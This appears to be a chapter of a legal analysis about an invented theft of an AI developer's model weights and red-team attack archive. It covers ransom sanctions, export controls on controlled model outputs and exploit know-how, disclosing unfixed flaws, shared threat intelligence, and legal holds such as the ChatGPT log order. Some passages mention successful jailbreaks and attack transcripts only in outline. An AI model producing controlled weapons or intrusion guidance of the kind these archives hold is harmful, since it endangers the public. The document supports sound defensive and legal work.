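The developer should report the demand to the FBI and CISA that day, whether or not it intends to pay, and contact OFAC if anything suggests that a blocked group or an embargoed country is involved. The developer is very unlikely to get an OFAC licence by Saturday. Routing the money through an office in Dublin would not avoid the problem, because Americans generally may not help a foreign company make a payment they could not make themselves.

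If the developer pays in December and investigators link the address to the Lazarus Group in March 2027, the payment was a violation from the start, because OFAC blocked the group in 2019. If the developer had seen no warning signs and reported the payment promptly, the starting figure for the fine would be about $189,000 at 2025 rates. If staff had seen evidence of the link and paid anyway, that figure could reach $20 million even with disclosure, and anyone who acted wilfully could face prison. If the sender was instead a criminal whom OFAC blocked only in March, the December payment would generally have been lawful, but a second instalment in April would not.

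The likely fine for an honest victim is therefore small compared with the ransom. The better reason to refuse is that paying would gain the developer very little, because the sender could take the $20 million, keep a copy of the weights and make the same demand in January.

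## What a leaked defensive data set adds

In the invented case, the thieves threaten in their ransom note to publish the 200,000 attack transcripts as well as the weights. The transcript archive is a thousandth of the size of the model, but the developer may owe more duties over it, and to more people. Anyone can read a transcript, whereas the weights are useless without a rack of expensive chips. The developer made the weights itself, but customers, testing firms, software makers and security agencies all have an interest in parts of the archive.

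Export law also treats the two files differently. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it took model weights off the control list but kept the entries on hacking know-how and on producing dangerous pathogens. A two-page answer in the archive can therefore need an export licence for a country even if the developer could send the whole model there without one.

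### Attack transcripts

The prompt and the model's reply in a transcript can raise separate legal problems. If a customer's prompt leaks, the developer may have to send the privacy and contract notices described earlier. The prompt may also contain a password or key that still works. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts containing unique web addresses and decoy login credentials between July and November. Outsiders opened the addresses and used the credentials for Amazon's cloud. A developer that loses an archive of prompts should therefore first search it for credentials and tell their owners to cancel them, even if no law requires notice.

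The model's reply can contain controlled information that no human wrote. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that the EAR and the arms-export rules (ITAR) define controlled information by its content, so it doesn't matter whether an engineer or a model produced it. The essay reports tests by the Law Reform Institute on public models from four leading American developers. When asked only straightforward questions, every model produced information that ITAR would probably control, in at least one category of military equipment. The testers didn't build anything to check the answers, so the tests don't show how often the information would work. The institute has kept the categories secret, an example of careful handling of defensive data.

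An archive of attacks probably holds more of these replies than ordinary chat logs, because it includes cases where the safeguards failed. Even if the model learned from public websites, the developer can't assume that a reply counts as published. According to Just Security, a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no single source contained, and an answer to one user is not publication.

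A record of a successful attack can also change a model's legal position. Techdirt noted at the time that the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's two models followed one reported jailbreak. A leaked archive could give officials thousands of examples of successful attacks.

### Malware and the know-how behind it

The EAR define "intrusion software", roughly, as software designed to evade a computer's monitoring or defeat its protections, and then to take data, change it or make the machine run outside instructions. BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) explain that an unpublished exploit is normally EAR99, so it needs no export licence for most destinations. The control list instead covers systems and software for generating, delivering or controlling intrusion software (ECCNs 4A005 and 4D004), and unpublished technology for developing it (4E001.c). A malware sample in the archive is therefore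 usually EAR99, but an analyst's notes on how to write something similar may be on the control list. However, ITAR may cover exploits made for military attacks.

These controls come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty countries coordinate their export lists. When BIS first proposed them for the United States in 2015, it received almost 300 comments, many from people worried about the effect on security research (BIS, 2022). In 2017, the Wassenaar countries agreed to exclude technology exchanged for two defensive purposes, and BIS later adopted the change. The EU and UK lists have equivalent entries and exclusions.

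The first purpose is *vulnerability disclosure*, reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. The second is *cyber incident response*, exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. Both the recipient and the purpose must qualify. A network administrator or the organiser of a bug-bounty programme (which pays people who report flaws) can qualify, but a researcher who only collects exploits does not. Akin Gump's *New Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2022) reproduces a further note that lets authorities check whether a company met the conditions.

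The contractor can't rely on this exclusion, because copying notes to a private server doesn't help anyone fix anything. A separate licence exception, set out in the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, lets Americans send most controlled cyber items to private recipients in countries such as Germany. If the theft counts as the contractor's export, a literal reading of this exception could cover the copy on a German server. But the exception would not apply if the contractor had reason to know that someone would use the notes to break into systems without permission, and a person who plans to publish them surely has reason to know this. The exception would generally be unavailable for a server in China.

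The same rules restrict whom the developer can ask for help. In one BIS example, an American expert trains a company's incident responders in a country such as China. The exception covers this training, but if officials of that country or consultants working for them also attend, the expert needs an export licence for any controlled material those attendees would receive.

### Reports of unfixed flaws

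Anyone who reads a report of an unfixed flaw learns where a program is weak before its users can protect themselves. Companies now hold many more of these reports because AI finds flaws quickly. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October 2026. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that monthly additions to the public catalogue of flaws doubled in 2026. Half of the flaws AI discovered let an attacker run code on a machine remotely.

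No general American law requires the holder of such a report to warn the software's maker, even after a thief steals the report. An attacked hospital might argue that the developer had a duty to warn because its careless security created the danger, but American courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses in negligence cases.

The duty is more likely to come from a disclosure agreement. A developer that reports a flaw through a maker's bug-bounty programme usually accepts terms that forbid it to reveal the flaw before a fix is ready. Whether a theft breaches those terms depends on whether the developer promised to keep the flaw secret or only to take reasonable care. The agreement may also require the developer to tell the maker about any unauthorised disclosure.

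Without an agreement, the developer has only the professional norm of coordinated disclosure to follow, under which the person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and waits, often for 90 days, before publishing details. Once a thief has the report, the developer should tell the maker immediately, even if it had planned to finish its analysis first. It should leave any public announcement to the maker where possible, because describing the flaw before a fix exists would help attackers who haven't seen the stolen archive.

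Export law rarely prevents this warning. BIS confirms that a researcher can privately send a foreign maker an exploit and the related know-how without an export licence. A maker on the Entity List is a harder case, since that list generally restricts EAR99 items too. BIS does not treat a plain alert naming the affected product as controlled cyber technology, so the developer could send that first and get advice before sending a working exploit.

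Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report a flaw in their products within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting it. The theft of a vulnerability report doesn't start that deadline, but a manufacturer that knows about the theft can watch for the first attack.

### Intelligence that others shared in confidence

Companies and governments exchange warnings about attackers, and many mark them with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which an international forum of incident-response teams maintains. A developer's staff might paste such a warning into a test of whether a model would help the attackers it describes. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) sets out who may receive each kind:

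- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only.
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT is for people in the recipient's organisation who need to know.
- TLP:AMBER is for the organisation and those of its clients who need to know.
- TLP:GREEN is for the wider security community, but not for public channels.
- TLP:CLEAR is for anyone.

The White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024) calls the protocol "not legally binding" but says the US government will follow marks on information people share voluntarily, unless law or policy conflicts. A developer can therefore mark its own report to the government TLP:AMBER and reasonably expect officials to respect the mark. But it can't cite somebody else's TLP:RED mark as a reason to withhold a legally required notice from a regulator.

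A contract can make the marks enforceable. The membership agreements of many industry groups that share intelligence require members to respect the marks, and a member that lost marked documents could face a claim or expulsion. Even without a contract, the developer should tell the originator about the leak, because the leaked warning may reveal how an agency or company was watching an attacker, who could now change methods.

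The marks also affect the investigation of the leak. CISA advises organisations not to give TLP:AMBER material to outside security suppliers without the originator's permission. If the developer hires a firm to examine the stolen archive, the developer needs that permission before the firm opens any TLP:AMBER files. The developer can still use what it learned from a document to protect others without showing them the document.

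### Biological, chemical and military test material

Developers test whether their models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. These tests need difficult questions and often expert answers for comparison. The expert answers can be more dangerous than the model, which may be wrong, because developers pay experts to give correct answers.

Under BIS's *Control Policy*, unpublished technology for producing listed pathogens, toxins and certain chemical ingredients needs an export licence for most countries. The main exception covers members of the Australia Group, 43 countries that coordinate controls on chemical and biological weapons. Technology for two toxin entries needs a licence for every destination. Before December 2023, the entries for pathogens, toxins and related technology required a licence for every destination, including allies, according to BIS (2023). These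 controls don't cover an answer that repeats a textbook, but they may cover an expert's unpublished correction of the textbook.

ITAR is stricter but applies to a smaller set of material. The eCFR's *Technical data* covers information required to design, produce or operate defence articles, and excludes public-domain information and general scientific principles taught in schools and universities. The US Munitions List, also in the eCFR, includes chemical warfare agents and some modified biological agents as defence articles. A general question about how diseases spread is therefore unlikely to count as technical data, but a detailed answer about a militarised agent could.

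Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that these rules obstruct the tests themselves. Many of the best experts are foreign, and showing controlled prompts or results to a British colleague in California is a deemed export to the UK. Getting permission can take a month or more, while competition pushes developers to finish testing within weeks. A developer can delay its product, test less well without foreign experts, or risk breaking the law. In October 2025 OpenAI complained to the White House about the same problem and asked for a general authorisation.

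The argument is strongest for ITAR. Canada, the UK and most EU countries belong to the Australia Group, so their citizens can usually see the EAR-controlled material without an export licence, as Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge. ITAR has no comparable exemption for biological agents. But both agencies can approve repeated transfers to named people for several years, so a developer that plans ahead may have to wait only once.

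The three authors want BIS and the State Department to publish guidance and create narrow exemptions for approved organisations. They also concede that export law gives companies a good reason to test a public model before releasing it, since they may be liable if it gives controlled information to foreigners.

The main objection to easier sharing is that the same material helps attackers, and every additional evaluator is another place it can leak from. The cyber exclusion is an encouraging precedent, but software makers can fix a flaw, after which the report loses most of its value. Nobody can fix weaknesses in human biology in the same way. A developer can strengthen its model's safeguards after a bad test result, but that does nothing to a copy of the weights that has already leaked.

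Even in software, finding flaws faster helps both attackers and defenders. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is changing how quickly attackers exploit flaws as well as how quickly people find them.

An exemption still seems worthwhile, because a developer that can't test properly may release a dangerous model without knowing it. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that organisations should keep their evaluation records for government review, and Just Security recommends extensive logging of models that staff use internally. Both measures would help an auditor, but they would also create the kind of archive that the contractor stole. An exemption should therefore include a security standard for those records and a date for deleting them.

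### Sorting the 200,000 transcripts

Suppose the developer's software sorts a copy of the archive on Sunday 13 December, leaving the original unchanged in case of a legal hold. Many transcripts fit several classes, so the software puts each one in the most urgent class it fits.

| Class | Transcripts | Action | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfixed flaws in other companies' software | 1,500 | Warn each maker the same day | Professional norm, and any disclosure agreement |
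| Biological or chemical answers | 2,400 | Limit access, have specialists classify the answers, and call the FBI | Export law limits access; the call is mostly voluntary |
| Military technical data | 100 | Limit access to US persons and contact the State Department | ITAR; a report is compulsory if the data went to China or another proscribed country |
| Malware and related notes | 8,000 | Separate the samples from the notes, and send new samples to antivirus companies | Export law for the notes; professional norm for the samples |
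| Marked threat intelligence | 3,000 | Tell the originators | Professional norm, or a membership agreement |
| Customers' and users' prompts | 45,000 | Get exposed credentials cancelled, then send notices | Privacy law and contracts |
| Attacks by the outside testing firm | 20,000 | Tell the firm | Contract |
| Attacks by the developer's own staff | 120,000 | Repeat them on the current model and strengthen its filters | Usually no duty to outsiders |

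The first three classes contain 4,000 transcripts. At ten minutes per transcript, 20 specialists would need just over four eight-hour days, so they could start on Monday and finish on Friday, two days before the files become public.

The developer has to choose these specialists carefully, because letting them read the transcripts can be a deemed export. A Canadian biologist in the California office could read most of the biological answers without an export licence, but an Indonesian colleague might need one, because Indonesia is not in the Australia Group. Each would need the State Department's approval to read the military data, unless they were a permanent resident of the United States.

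The developer shouldn't wait for the whole review before warning software makers. A company that hears about its flaw on Monday has six days to work on a fix before the posting, while one that hears on Friday has two.

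## Material under legal hold

The developer's staff work on a copy when they sort the stolen transcripts, because the original archive is now evidence. American courts expect a company that foresees a lawsuit to keep anything relevant to it. This duty can be awkward after a leak, because the quickest way to make private or dangerous files safe is to delete them.

### The duty to preserve

The duty to preserve evidence comes from judges' decisions. *Rule 37(e) Today* (Allman, 2015) describes the doctrine of *spoliation*, which penalises the loss of evidence that someone else needs for "pending or reasonably foreseeable litigation". The duty can therefore begin before anyone sues. A letter threatening a claim or a company's own plan to sue normally triggers it.

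From then on the company must suspend its routine deletion of relevant material, as a New York judge explained in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003). The duty also covers files that a cloud host stores for the company, but the company's efforts to preserve material need only be reasonable and proportionate to the case.

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) governs the loss of electronic information. Grimm (2015) lists three findings a judge must make before imposing sanctions: the company should have kept the information for litigation, it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and nobody can restore or replace it. If a firewall supplier has a second copy of a network log that the developer overwrote, a judge cannot sanction the developer under the rule.

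If the log is permanently lost and this harms the opponent's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting the opponent tell the jury about the missing log. The harshest penalties require a finding that the company meant to deprive its opponent of the information. The judge may then tell the jury to presume that the log was unfavourable, or decide the whole case against the company. Breaking a specific court order is riskier, because Rule 37(b) allows a wide range of penalties and its text does not require intent to deprive the opponent of information.

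According to *Rule 37(e)*, an article in *Judicature*, ignoring a separate legal duty to keep records can also count as evidence of intent if the company knew about the duty and usually obeyed it. This could apply to a defence contractor that wiped the system images it had to keep for 90 days after a break-in.

### The ChatGPT logs

The best-known hold on AI data comes from the copyright case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI in December 2023. The newspaper wanted records of users' conversations to see how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ...". The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

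According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and most business customers who connected their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or customers whose contracts meant OpenAI never stored their prompts.

OpenAI (2025) objected that people use ChatGPT for household budgets, wedding vows and confidential business plans, and that the preservation order overrode their decisions to delete. It already kept tens of billions of conversations normally, which it considered plenty for a sample. Judge Wang was concerned that people who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall might be more likely to delete the evidence. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June, calling this a "permissible inference" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To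 Preserve User Data* (2025)).

The inference was reasonable, but it didn't require keeping everything. OpenAI argued that, on the newspapers' figures, at least 99.994 per cent of the data had nothing to do with their claims. If so, a random sample of a million deleted chats would contain at most about 60 relevant ones, which would be enough to notice if deleted chats were twice as likely to be relevant as retained ones. The court did order a comparison of this kind after a hearing on 27 May 2025, but the result is redacted in the public version of a later court filing. The hold on everything else continued for four more months.

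OpenAI's duty to set aside new logs ended on 26 September 2025 under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of listed websites, wherever the users were.

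The newspapers received a different set of logs. They had asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, which predated the order, and accepted 20 million as a first step. OpenAI resisted handing over the 20 million, but Judge Stein ruled against it on 5 January 2026, finding that Judge Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the logs' relevance (MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026)). In March Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more, from before it had a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

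In a motion of July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse OpenAI of destroying evidence by deleting billions of conversations after the Times sued and continuing to delete after the May order. They say these deletions forced OpenAI to replace over a million conversations in the agreed sample. They also complain that the first version of the sample, delivered in December 2025, had more than 19 billion redactions. Judge Wang called that version "unusable", and OpenAI supplied one with fewer redactions in January.

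The newspapers want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury that ChatGPT substantially and systematically reproduced their articles. OpenAI replied that the newspapers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case (MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026)). OpenAI had told the court in June 2025 that it was preserving the text of new conversations. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion. The main copyright question was also undecided in early November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

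### How a hold enlarges a leak

OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days, so a chat that an American user deleted on 1 June 2025 would have been gone by early July, and a thief who broke in that autumn could not have taken it. But under the October order, OpenAI had to keep the chat indefinitely.

Held data is also likely to be more sensitive than the average log, because people delete the conversations they least want anyone to see and a legal hold preserves them. Producing the data as evidence creates more copies, some of which the opponent's lawyers and experts can access. According to The Decoder, OpenAI warned that keeping logs for longer, especially deleted chats, would create new risks of a breach.

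A company can reduce the danger without breaking the hold. OpenAI says it stores the held chats separately and that only a small, audited legal and security team can open them. This is safer than leaving them on the systems staff use every day. A company would also be wise to keep a list of what the store contains, because if it loses held logs, it still has to notify the people affected, who may believe their chats disappeared long ago.

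If the company had the data because of a court order, that doesn't excuse weak security. A theft doesn't end the hold either, and the company must keep preserving its own copy.

### When an opponent's documents leak

Companies in a lawsuit often have to give each other secrets. They usually do so under a *protective order*, in which the court limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. The material can still leak from the opponent's law firm or an expert's laptop.

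The federal court for the Northern District of California publishes a model order for cases involving trade secrets and other highly sensitive information. Under this order, a party that learns it has disclosed protected material to an unauthorised person must immediately tell the "designating party" in writing. The designating party is whoever marked the material confidential, and may be someone outside the lawsuit, such as a testing firm whose attacks the developer had to hand over. The party that disclosed the material must also use its best efforts to retrieve the copies, inform the recipients of the order's terms, and ask them to sign an agreement to be bound by it.

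The model order does not require anyone to notify the people whose details are in the documents. If a newspaper's expert lost some of the ChatGPT logs under such an order, the newspaper would have to tell OpenAI, and OpenAI would have to work out what duties it had to its users. That might be hard, because OpenAI masked identifying details before producing the logs.

The wording also suits a misdirected email better than a theft, since a firm whose files were stolen by hackers can say that it disclosed nothing. Parties who exchange model weights or attack transcripts should add a clause that covers theft and sets a deadline in hours. They should also name weights expressly, because the model order's definition of source code does not mention them. The order has strict rules for source code, which the other side inspects on a computer without internet access.

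Leaked files may include a company's correspondence with its lawyers. Such correspondence is normally *privileged*, meaning an opponent can't demand it or use it as evidence, but a company can waive the privilege by disclosing it. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), a company that hands over privileged documents by mistake in a federal case keeps the privilege if it took reasonable care to prevent the mistake and acted promptly to correct it. After the company gives notice, the opponent must return, sequester or destroy the documents and may not use them until the court resolves the claim.

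Rule 502(d) offers better protection. It lets a federal judge order in advance that disclosures connected with the case do not waive privilege or work-product protection, and the order binds every other federal and state court. A company with such an order does not have to prove that it was careful.

It is less clear that either provision covers a theft, because the company has not disclosed anything in the case. Judges have mostly reached a similar result without relying on them. In *Resolution Trust Corp. v. Dean* (1993), a federal court in Arizona held that a privileged memo kept its protection after someone leaked it to the press without permission. A company should still write to known recipients at once, since a court may treat a long silence as indifference.

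### Demands for deletion

A leak usually creates its own legal hold. The developer will anticipate claims by customers and probably plans to sue the thief, so it has to keep system images, access logs and staff messages about the incident. Meanwhile, customers and data suppliers may invoke the deletion clauses in their contracts, and users may ask the developer to erase their prompts.

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased unless the company needs it to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. Another exception covers legal obligations, but only those under EU or member-state law, so an American court order doesn't qualify. The developer must therefore rely on the exception for claims and show that it needs the particular data. It could justify keeping a prompt that the contractor copied, but not every prompt the same user ever wrote. California's privacy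 law also lets companies keep data for legal claims.

European and American courts both weigh the need for evidence against privacy. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), the EU Court of Justice said that a national court deciding whether to order the production of personal data must consider the interests of the people concerned, and whether masking their names would be enough. American judges also consider foreign privacy law, but they give it less weight. In *Finjan v. Zscaler* (2019), a federal court in California ordered a company to produce an employee's emails despite its objection that the GDPR protected them. The parties agreed to exclude European logs from the OpenAI hold, so the exclusion is weak evidence of what a judge would decide.

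Regulators can also demand deletion, sometimes of a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete algorithms it had developed with users' photos. A company that must delete something for a regulator but keep it for a court should tell both, and ask the court to approve a way to meet both obligations.

The usual solution is a sealed copy. A neutral party, often a forensic firm, takes one encrypted copy of the evidence and stores it offline. The company then deletes the material from its working systems and tells whoever asked for the deletion what remains, why, and when it will review the decision. This doesn't fully satisfy a person who wants their data gone, but it stops the company from using the data and means a later theft would expose much less.

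### Telling a recipient to destroy the file

A developer's first instinct may be to order anyone who has the weights to delete them, which could destroy evidence. A recipient's copy may show when it arrived, who sent it and where it went next. If the recipient expects to be sued, deleting the copy could be spoliation. Destroying it to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

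In *WeRide v. Huang* (2020), the judge struck out the defence of a company accused of receiving a rival's source code, because it had not preserved evidence. WeRide, which develops self-driving cars, alleged that former executives had taken its code to the company. After WeRide sued, the company left automatic email deletion running, and its staff moved to an app with disappearing messages.

The developer's letter should therefore tell a recipient to stop using the file, disconnect the machine that holds it and give a neutral examiner a copy before deleting anything. Similarly, when a judge orders a seizure under federal trade-secret law, the court takes custody of the device, keeps it off any network unless both sides agree, and can appoint a *special master*, an independent official, to isolate the stolen material. A hobbyist who downloaded the weights from a public link would usually need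 only to sign a statement giving the date and source of the download, then delete the file.

### The sealed copy in the invented case

The Californian developer's duty to preserve evidence begins by Sunday 13 December 2026, when it confirms the theft and can foresee several lawsuits. If its network logs overwrite themselves after seven days, the record of the contractor's transfer on Thursday 10 December would disappear on the 17th, so the developer has to switch off the overwriting on the 13th. It should also ask its cloud host to do the same.

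On Monday the European insurer cancels its contract and demands the deletion of its claims records. A user in Lyon asks the developer to erase three prompts about her illness, which are all in the stolen archive. The developer sends encrypted copies of the archive and the insurer's records to a forensic firm, and the developer's outside lawyers keep the key. The developer can then delete the records and the three prompts from its own systems. Because the firm can't read the copies, storing them does not reveal the archive's military data to any foreign employees it has.

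The weights need different treatment because an exact image of the server they came from would contain another complete copy of the 2 TB file, which the developer wants to avoid. The developer can propose an image that replaces the weights with a *hash*, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single number. One master copy of the weights, which the developer already has, would then be enough to check the fingerprint or identify a leaked file. The developer should first get the other side's agreement or the judge's approval, because it could otherwise be accused of removing something else from the image.

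The contractor's server abroad holds the best evidence of who received the files. The developer should ask the court to have the examiner copy the server before anyone wipes it. If the host refuses, the developer may need help from a court in that country.

The developer has until December 2029, three years after it discovered the theft, to sue under federal trade-secret law. A lawsuit filed near that date could keep the sealed copy, including the Lyon user's three prompts, at the forensic firm into the 2030s.
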